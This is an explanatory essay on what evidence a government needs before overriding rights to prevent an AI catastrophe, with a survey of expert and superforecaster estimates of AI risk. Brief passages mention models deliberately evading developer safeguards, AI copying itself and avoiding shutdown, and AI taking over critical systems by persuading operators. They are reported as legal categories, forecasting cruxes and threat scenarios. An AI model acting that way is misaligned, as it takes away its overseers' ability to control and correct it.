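# Evidential standards for overriding rights when expert estimates of AI catastrophe disagree

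## What does it mean to override a right because of a risk?

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill much or all of humanity. One fear is that developers will train systems more capable than people and fail to control them. Another is that someone will use such systems to make a weapon, such as an engineered virus. Others with a fair claim to expertise think these outcomes are very unlikely, and the two groups' probability estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

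Governments have to make policy while experts still disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe. They can order companies to disclose information, forbid certain research, or back technologies that many citizens object to, and most of these steps conflict with somebody's rights. How strong must the evidence of a catastrophe be before a government may act against people's rights to prevent it? The question is partly moral and partly legal, and the disagreement makes it harder because it is not obvious how much a disputed danger should count.

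### Three measures a government might take

What it means to override a right probably depends a good deal on what the government proposes to do. Requiring AI developers to report incidents is a fairly light burden, though they lose some confidentiality and must speak when they might prefer not to. California enacted such a requirement, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that these incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model's deliberate evasion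 of its developer's safeguards.

A halt on training the largest models would go much further. For a fixed period, the government would forbid any training run above a set amount of computing power. Companies would lose the use of equipment they had paid for, and researchers would lose the freedom to pursue a line of inquiry. People who would benefit from better models, including some patients, would have to wait.

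In the most indirect measure, a government might promote embryo selection or germline editing to raise intelligence, in the hope that some of the children would become more capable AI safety researchers than the world would otherwise have. In embryo selection, parents use genetic predictions to choose which of several embryos created by in vitro fertilisation to implant. In germline editing, a laboratory alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child and later descendants inherit the change. Critics object that the child cannot consent, that the practice may undermine the equal standing of disabled people, and that women may come under pressure to undergo medical procedures. Prospective parents may invoke reproductive freedom in its defence. A government that went ahead despite the objections would be relying on a forecast about AI and on a guess that the danger will not arrive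 until the children have grown up.

### Absolute rights, qualified rights and emergencies

Philosophers usually analyse a right of this kind as a claim, which one person has against another when the other owes them a duty. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, compared rights to trumps in a card game because they take priority over ordinary goals such as national wealth. Some rights outrank others, just as some trumps do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights gives the example of an ambulance with its siren on, which has priority over a driver who would otherwise have the right of way.

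Human rights law protects some rights more strictly than others. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the member states of the Council of Europe, freedom from torture is an absolute right, which means it has no exceptions. Officials could not justify torturing an engineer by the size of the danger, even if they believed it would lead them to a dangerous hidden model. Respect for private and family life is a qualified right, which the state may limit by ordinary law to protect other people or the wider public interest. The right to liberty falls between the two. The Council of Europe's *The obligation to respect human rights* classes it as unqualified, so the state may not simply weigh it against the public interest, but it has specific exceptions. Companies also hold Convention rights, which matters when AI developers object to a measure.

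Derogation is a separate measure, in which a state formally and temporarily suspends some of its human rights obligations during a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Romania locked down its population and derogated from the guarantee of free movement in the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the Court did not have to judge the derogation in the case that followed, because the applicant had complained only of a loss of liberty and the Court found that the article on liberty did not apply.

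Free movement is a qualified right even in normal times, so the same right can be subject to both ordinary limits and derogation. The Court first asks whether the ordinary limits cover what the state did, and considers the derogation only if they do not.

Even in an emergency, states may not derogate from the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment, or from the right to life, except for deaths that result from lawful acts of war. *Absolute rights*, from the Estonian human rights guide Inimõigustegiid, notes that non-derogable rights are a wider class than absolute rights and include some that the state can lawfully restrict. The right to life is one of them, since police may lawfully kill an attacker in some circumstances.

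Philosophers dispute whether any moral right, as distinct from a legal one, is absolute. Alan Gewirth argued that the right not to become the victim of a homicidal project is. Critics usually reply by asking whether one might kill a single person to save a billion. Someone who answers yes rejects Gewirth's claim and may be a threshold deontologist, who holds that rights bind until the harm from respecting them passes some high level. Policymakers weighing AI catastrophe also have to consider deaths on that scale, but only as a probability.

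### Acting against a right that still holds

A standard example comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, and a version of it appears in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford, 2025). A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard will die without shelter. She finds an empty cabin, breaks a window and survives. Nearly everyone agrees that she acted permissibly, but they disagree about what happened to the owner's right.

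Specificationists hold that a fully stated right includes its exceptions, so a cabin's owner has no claim against a hiker who must use the cabin to survive. Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson held instead that the owner's claim still applies but the hiker's survival outweighs it. In Thomson's terms, the hiker *infringes* the right without *violating* it. The hiker overrides the owner's right only on this second account, because to override a right is to act against one that still holds, on the ground that something weightier justifies it.

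The main evidence for the second account is that the hiker ought to pay for the window afterwards, which is hard to explain if the owner had no claim against her. Feinberg and Thomson also objected that nobody could ever write out all the exceptions, and that a right with every exception built in could only be the conclusion of an argument about who should prevail, not a reason in it.

If a large enough danger removes AI developers' rights, a government that halts their work owes them nothing, even if the danger turns out to have been imaginary. If the danger only overrides their rights, the government may owe them compensation, or at least an explanation and an early end to the halt.

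Spafford concludes that infringing a right does not automatically create a duty to compensate. In one of his cases, a stranger who walks up to someone to ask for help is the identical twin of a mass murderer whose picture has been on the news. The frightened person knocks the stranger out. The stranger still had a right not to be hit, but Spafford thinks it unfair to make someone who reasoned carefully from misleading evidence bear the whole cost. A government that acted on a sound reading of the evidence and was wrong would be in a similar position, though the unfairness seems smaller because a state can spread the cost over all its taxpayers.

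### A certain intrusion and an uncertain harm

The hiker knows she will die unless she breaks into the cabin, whereas a government facing AI risk does not know whether a catastrophe will happen. Suppose instead that the sky is clear when she reaches the cabin. One guide tells her there is a 10% chance of a deadly storm, and another, equally experienced, puts it at 0.1%. She will certainly break the window if she goes in, but the shelter would protect her only from a storm that will probably not come, and the guides disagree about how likely it is.

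Philosophers who write about rights and risk mostly discuss acts whose benefit is fairly sure but which might violate someone's rights. Driving a friend to the airport, for example, carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* argues that we can't sensibly forbid every act with such a chance, since nearly every act has one. A halt on AI training is the reverse case, because it would intrude on rights from the first day while its benefit is uncertain.

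The benefit is also smaller than the probability of catastrophe suggests. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% without a halt and 4% with one, the halt reduces the risk by one percentage point. A measure can therefore fail either because the danger was never real or because the measure would not have reduced it. Promoting embryo selection is especially likely to fail for the second reason, since so many steps separate it from any improvement in AI safety.

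Preventing a catastrophe protects rights as well as welfare, because the people it would kill have a right to life. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states must take active steps to safeguard rights (positive obligations) as well as refrain from interfering with them (negative obligations). A government that allows a dangerous technology to go ahead exposes its population to a risk that most of them never accepted. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A small group of companies putting everyone's lives at risk might well fail this test.

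But the right to life cannot be a right against all risk. Any technology that pollutes a little or has occasional accidents will harm somebody, and governments permit many such technologies with good reason. So people who invoke the right to life need evidence too, and they can offer mostly probabilities.

### The probability of something that can happen only once

A probability is easiest to understand as a frequency. An insurer can estimate the share of houses that burn down each year because it has records of many houses. No such records exist for human extinction, and some people conclude that giving it a probability is meaningless.

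The same objection would apply to ordinary elections. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of asking, in the summer of 2016, how likely Hillary Clinton was to win the US presidency. That election would take place once, so a strict frequentist had nothing to count. On the subjective interpretation, the question has an answer because a probability is a person's degree of belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it by betting. If someone would either buy or sell, for 30 cents, a bet that pays a dollar when an event happens, that person's probability for the event is 30%.

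Degrees of belief still have to fit together. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a dollar bet on rain, and another 60 cents for a dollar bet on no rain, has spent $1.20 on a pair of bets that will return exactly one dollar. Avoiding sure losses of this sort requires following the rules of probability. (With extinction the betting has to stay imaginary, since nobody would be left to collect.)

Consistency does not determine what probability someone should give to catastrophe, since one person can consistently say 0.1% and another 20%. Some philosophers therefore want a further notion, evidential probability, which measures how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. Timothy Williamson, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, observes that evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis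 even when everyone is certain of it. Others doubt that such probabilities exist. People whose rights are at stake have reason to hope that they do, because the fact that experts feel 10% sure is a poor justification for a restriction unless the evidence supports something near 10%.

### Burden, standard and weight

Suppose a government proposes the halt and developers challenge it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The government might have to show that the training is dangerous, or the developers might have to show that it is safe. When there is little evidence, the choice of who bears this burden can be enough to decide the outcome.

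The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden of proof to win. In an ordinary civil case, on the common probabilistic reading, the claim must be more than 50% likely. A criminal conviction requires a much higher probability. Courts refuse to put a figure on "beyond reasonable doubt", though writers often assume 90% or 95%, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* reports. American law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence".

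The legal scholar John Kaplan derived such figures from the cost of mistakes. Let P be the probability of guilt, G the badness of acquitting a guilty person, and I the badness of convicting an innocent one. A court that wants to keep expected harm low should convict when P × G is greater than (1 − P) × I, which rearranges to

P > 1 / (1 + G/I).

The standard of proof is 50% if convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and 90% if it is nine times worse. But a standard set this way changes with the stakes of each case. Dworkin held that accused people have a right to consistency in how much importance the law attaches to wrongly convicting them, and a changing standard seems to violate that right. AI developers could make the same complaint if officials required less evidence against them whenever they imagined a larger disaster.

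American judges have had to set a standard of proof for predicted harm before. In the 1970s Texas sought to confine Frank O'Neal Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted he was ill but disputed the prediction that he would be dangerous. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) wrote for the Supreme Court that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides. The Court held that confinement was too serious for the ordinary civil standard. It also held that the Constitution did not require the criminal standard, partly because psychiatry is so fallible that a state might never be able to prove future danger beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court chose a standard between the two.

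Some of this applies to AI, since a standard that no forecast could meet would rule out acting on any forecast. But the psychiatrists could draw on their patient's history of threats and assaults, while AI forecasters have no past catastrophes to study. Burger also reasoned that doctors and family would keep watching the patient and could correct a mistake. That reasoning applies to a halt, which a government can lift if it proves unnecessary, but not to an edit to a child's genome, which can't be undone.

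A standard of proof differs from a probability threshold, which is the lowest probability of catastrophe that would justify a given measure. A legislature might decide that a 1% chance of extinction justifies a halt and still demand clear and convincing evidence that the chance is at least 1%.

The weight of evidence is how much good evidence supports a probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced the idea in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 treatise on probability. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. A much-discussed legal puzzle shows why this might matter. A thousand people watch a rodeo for which the organisers issued only 499 tickets. The organisers sue one spectator for gate-crashing and offer no other evidence. The probability that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%, which meets the civil standard of proof,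 yet a verdict against the spectator seems plainly unjust. One explanation is that the evidence has too little weight, because nobody has looked for a ticket stub or questioned any witnesses.

A 5% chance of catastrophe could likewise rest on decades of accident records or on a few informed guesses. Keynes was unsure how much importance to attach to weight, and he thought people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases. Even so, weight gives the reporting duty an advantage over the halt and the reproductive measure, because incident reports would add to the evidence behind the estimate whether they raised it or lowered it.

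## How far apart are forecasts of AI catastrophe, and has either side proved more accurate?

Researchers have been collecting estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe for about ten years, from people who build or study AI and from people who are good at forecasting. There is also a record of how some of the forecasters did on questions that now have answers.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought two groups into the same discussion. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one group consisted of experts on dangers such as nuclear war, disease and AI. The other consisted of superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly over short horizons. The 169 participants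 included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others. They could reward accuracy directly on questions that resolve within a few years, but questions about dates as distant as 2100 resolve too late for that. For these they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. The idea is that a forecaster's best guess at a careful stranger's answer is their own best estimate of the truth.

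In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that reciprocal scoring works for AI. The method assumes that extra effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth, which they consider doubtful where there is little evidence to find. They add that participants in any later tournament could start from the medians of the first one. If estimates converge, that might show only that the forecasters have read the same report.

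The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Extinction here means a fall in the human population to below 5,000. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the AI experts' was 12%. The experts' median was therefore about eight times as high for extinction and nearly six times as high for catastrophe.

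Estimates varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Among superforecasters, the top quarter gave 1% or more, and the bottom quarter gave numbers very close to zero. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower figure than the typical superforecaster. Although the groups' averages differ, describing this as a dispute between two professions is a little misleading.

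Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written explanations and found hardly any quantitative models. Some forecasters imagined AI taking over critical systems by persuading the people who run them, while others imagined it looking for resources in space and leaving the Earth alone. This suggests that the estimates, though not worthless, have low weight in Keynes's sense.

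### Why the two sides stayed apart

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, half of them sceptical about AI risk and half concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

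Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. The median estimate was initially 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. After eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate may have contributed little to even this small change, since many participants did not attribute their revisions to arguments they had heard.

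The organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the ratio of more than 160 between the two groups' forecasts doesn't measure how much experts disagree in general. The project does show that such a gap can persist even when both sides make an effort to resolve it.

Misunderstanding seems a poor explanation for the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers also asked whether the groups expected different things from AI in the next few years. They had participants look for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding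 shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

The sides also differed little about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would acquire goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill every human, and how well society would respond to danger.

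When the organisers widened the question to the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or well-being, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Many of the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well, but thought any disaster would take much longer.

The specific disagreements stemmed from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the extinctions of other large animals after humans arrived on their continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first. Both approaches are generally reasonable, since long arguments about the future usually fail somewhere, but any new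 danger lacks a precedent until it happens.

A government may not be able to count on more research to settle the dispute soon. Better tests of AI models would add evidence, but if people disagree mainly about how to reason about unprecedented events, one more test result may leave most of the gap between their forecasts.

### What forecasters think now

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. The group's *FAQ* on its method lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts used several wordings to ask about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers answered 10% or more.

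Including disempowerment makes this event broader than extinction, since a future in which everyone survives but machines permanently run the world would count. Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the tournament's definition of global catastrophe. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe an unconditional probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

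The panel also asked for forecasts under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The corresponding probabilities of a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

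The eight-point difference may not measure the benefit of slowing AI down, because forecasters were comparing worlds that might differ in other ways too. They did write that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But progress could also be slow because the technology hits a technical barrier, and a world like that is probably safer than one in which governments hold back a technology that companies already know how to build.

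Superforecasters on the panel no longer appear to be the group that expects AI to have little effect. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Such an event would be far smaller than one that kills a tenth of humanity.

In September 2026 the institute also collected forecasts from four leading AI models, because an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. The models' median forecast was 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, each more than twice the median expert's figure. But the four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and even a model that predicts ordinary events well has as few precedents to draw on as a person does.

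Some prominent researchers are much more worried than any of these medians suggests. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Harford (2026) quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)*, a column sceptical of such figures. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, gave no number but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

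Some surveys produce high figures because they define catastrophe broadly. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 categories of AI risk. They judged each of 18 categories more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, but also damage to democracy or privacy on a civilisational scale, or losses of $100 billion, for example from a cyberattack.

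| Forecasters | Event | Horizon | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | None | 2.13% (median) |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | None | 12% (median) |
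| Sceptics in the collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | None | 0.12% (median) |
| Concerned group in the collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | None | 20% (median) |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date, or 100 years | None | 5% or 10% (median, by wording) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | None | 5% (median) |
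| Expert panel, 2026 | Same | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Same | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% (median) |
| Four AI models, 2026 | Same | 2100 | None | 12.3% (median) |
| MIT panel, 2026 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or grave damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | None | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risk categories |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | About ten years | None | Over 10% |

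Few of these rows are comparable, but the tournament, the expert panel and the AI models answered nearly the same question about the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their estimates range from about 2% to about 12%. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave 5%, less than half the median AI expert's estimate in 2022. AI advanced enormously in between, so the difference probably reflects which experts each organiser invited more than any reassuring news.

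Hubinger gives extinction within ten years a higher probability than the median panel expert gives a less severe event over three quarters of a century, so differences in definition can't explain the gap between their estimates.

These forecasts can also mislead governments deciding what to do, because most forecasters try to predict what will actually happen, including how governments will respond. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A low forecast of catastrophe may partly reflect an expectation that someone will intervene, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that intervention is unnecessary.

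### Who was right about questions with known answers?

If one side had clearly forecast better so far, a government would have a reason to listen to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

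On AI, though, the domain experts did better than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For the scores AI reached on three other tests, the superforecasters' and experts' probabilities were 9.3% and 21.4% on MATH (competition problems), 7.2% and 25% on MMLU (broad knowledge), and 20.1% and 43.5% on QuALITY (reading long texts).

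Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more severely. The four results amount to perhaps one or two separate pieces of evidence, because all four depended on how fast language models improved in general, and someone who misjudged that speed would get them all wrong. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

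The experts may also have leaned the right way on AI by luck. On climate technology, the tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by more than superforecasters did. The climate experts and AI experts were different people, but experts who are generally optimistic about their own fields would produce this pattern even without special insight into AI.

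More recent evidence points the same way as the Olympiad. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the institute's panel, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that experts had done better, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected more progress than most of the panel. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

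AI researchers have also made very large forecasting errors. Todd cites AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of over 1,000 respondents, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In the summer of 2025, the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Superforecasters most often chose the level of credit cards, a "technology of the decade". Nine months later, they most often chose the level of electricity, a technology of the century. Their average rating rose about twice as much as the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.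 The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that does nearly all non-physical work better than most professionals. The median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The median expert put that 50% date at 2050.

Being wrong about AI's abilities only partly implies being wrong about its dangers. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance in 2025. If rapid progress were certain, the median expert's probability of catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 5% to 10% on the 2026 figures. That increase is significant, but the tournament's medians for extinction differed nearly eightfold, and the two sides in the 2023 collaboration already agreed that powerful AI was coming. The Olympiad result shows who misjudged the speed of progress,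 but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill people.

The institute also sorted tournament participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of forecasters were neither noticeably more nor less worried about catastrophe. These results don't support dismissing AI risk because superforecasters have good records, or accepting it because the experts made more accurate forecasts about mathematics.

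Accuracy on 38 questions is a rough measure. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

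### Could anyone detect an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no realistic track record could show whether a forecaster exaggerates the risk of extinction. They don't object to putting a probability on a unique event, but they argue that estimates of AI extinction rest on neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so a forecaster can appeal only to a record of good judgement on other questions. They also argue that even an excellent record can hide large overestimates of rare events.

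Their thought experiment has two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance, which is ten thousand times too high. F is the better forecaster by construction. The question is how many predictions an observer would need before F could be expected, with 95% confidence, to have the better score.

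The answer depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under both rules, forecasters get their best score on average by reporting the probability they believe.

Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of events have a true probability below the floor, and on all the others G is as good as F. On that small fraction, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to order ε² and ε³. Meanwhile luck makes scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1 per event, so the average over N events has a random error of about √(0.1/N). To see F's advantage through this noise,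 the observer needs

N of order 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

When ε is 0.01, that is about a hundred million predictions under the first rule and a trillion under the second. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

The arithmetic gives roughly the right scale, but the conclusion seems too strong. The numbers are so large because F and G predict different events and 99 in every 100 of these have nothing to do with G's fault, so luck on those predictions outweighs the results of the few that matter. An observer who suspected G of exaggerating would ask only about rare events. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probabilities are almost zero. Probably none will happen. If 1% had been right for each, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99 to the power of 300,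 or about 5%. So a few hundred well-chosen questions could expose a habit of never going below 1%.

Smaller exaggerations take longer to expose. If a forecaster gives a probability of one in 10,000 to events that practically never happen, the same test needs about 30,000 such events to detect the exaggeration. That is far fewer than a trillion, but no forecasting tournament has come near 30,000.

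A second obstacle, which is harder to overcome, is that the test would have to use events that can happen many times, such as bank failures, earthquakes and coups. Someone who predicted these perfectly might still be hopeless at predicting what AI will do. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the forecast, because skill with elections is no guide to aliens. The objection also applies to low estimates of AI risk, since a superforecaster's record on elections and trade disputes is not much reason to trust the estimate of 0.38%.

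Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the logarithmic score treats underestimates and overestimates differently. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose a higher number. But the penalty applies only after the event. Until then, whoever gives the lower number scores slightly better every time, which is partly why the rule that nothing would change did so well in the tournament. For extinction, the penalty can never be applied, so a forecaster's record can't show whether they underestimated or overestimated the risk.

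The higher number is also not clearly an exaggeration. A forecaster might find three accounts of AI equally plausible, two of which make the risk practically zero and one of which makes it 3%. The median is then practically zero and the mean is about 1%. The logarithmic score rewards reporting the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call a true belief. But the mean seems right for deciding whether to take precautions, because it is the forecaster's overall probability of disaster.

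### Who chooses to make these forecasts?

If track records can't correct a bias, how people came to be in the sample matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect estimates to be too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who thinks a technology is that powerful will naturally take its dangers seriously. The AI safety community is small and close-knit, and giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to its cause. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so people already worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

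The studies' methods add to this. The 2023 collaboration recruited its concerned group through people who fund or campaign for work on AI risk. About half of the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts who stayed through months of discussion about human extinction probably found the subject unusually important. Critics of the AI Impacts survey have suggested that worried researchers were more likely to respond.

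Other pressures push estimates of the risk down. People who think advanced AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason not to help build it, so a survey of AI researchers will miss some of the most worried. Many of those who remain earn their living from the technology, which gives them a motive to believe it is safe. Superforecasters earned their title on questions about the next few months or years, where assuming that things will stay much as they are usually works. That habit could mislead them badly about a technology that breaks with past trends, and it seems to have done so for AI's performance in mathematics.

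Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for suspecting underestimates less persuasive, and they set them aside mainly because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That view can't show which way the estimates are biased. No study has measured the size of either effect, and doing so would be hard because nobody has recorded the opinions of the people who decline to take part.

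Loyalty to one's own side may matter as well. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be sensible, since a colleague's change of mind is evidence that a good argument has emerged. But it also means that forecasters in each camp rely on one another's judgment, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached the same estimate independently.

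## What should a decision-maker believe when the forecasters disagree?

An official can't find out which forecasters have been right about human extinction, but still needs a probability to work with. Philosophers have spent about twenty years on a simpler version of this problem. They ask how far a person should change their opinion after learning that an equally capable person has studied the same evidence and disagrees.

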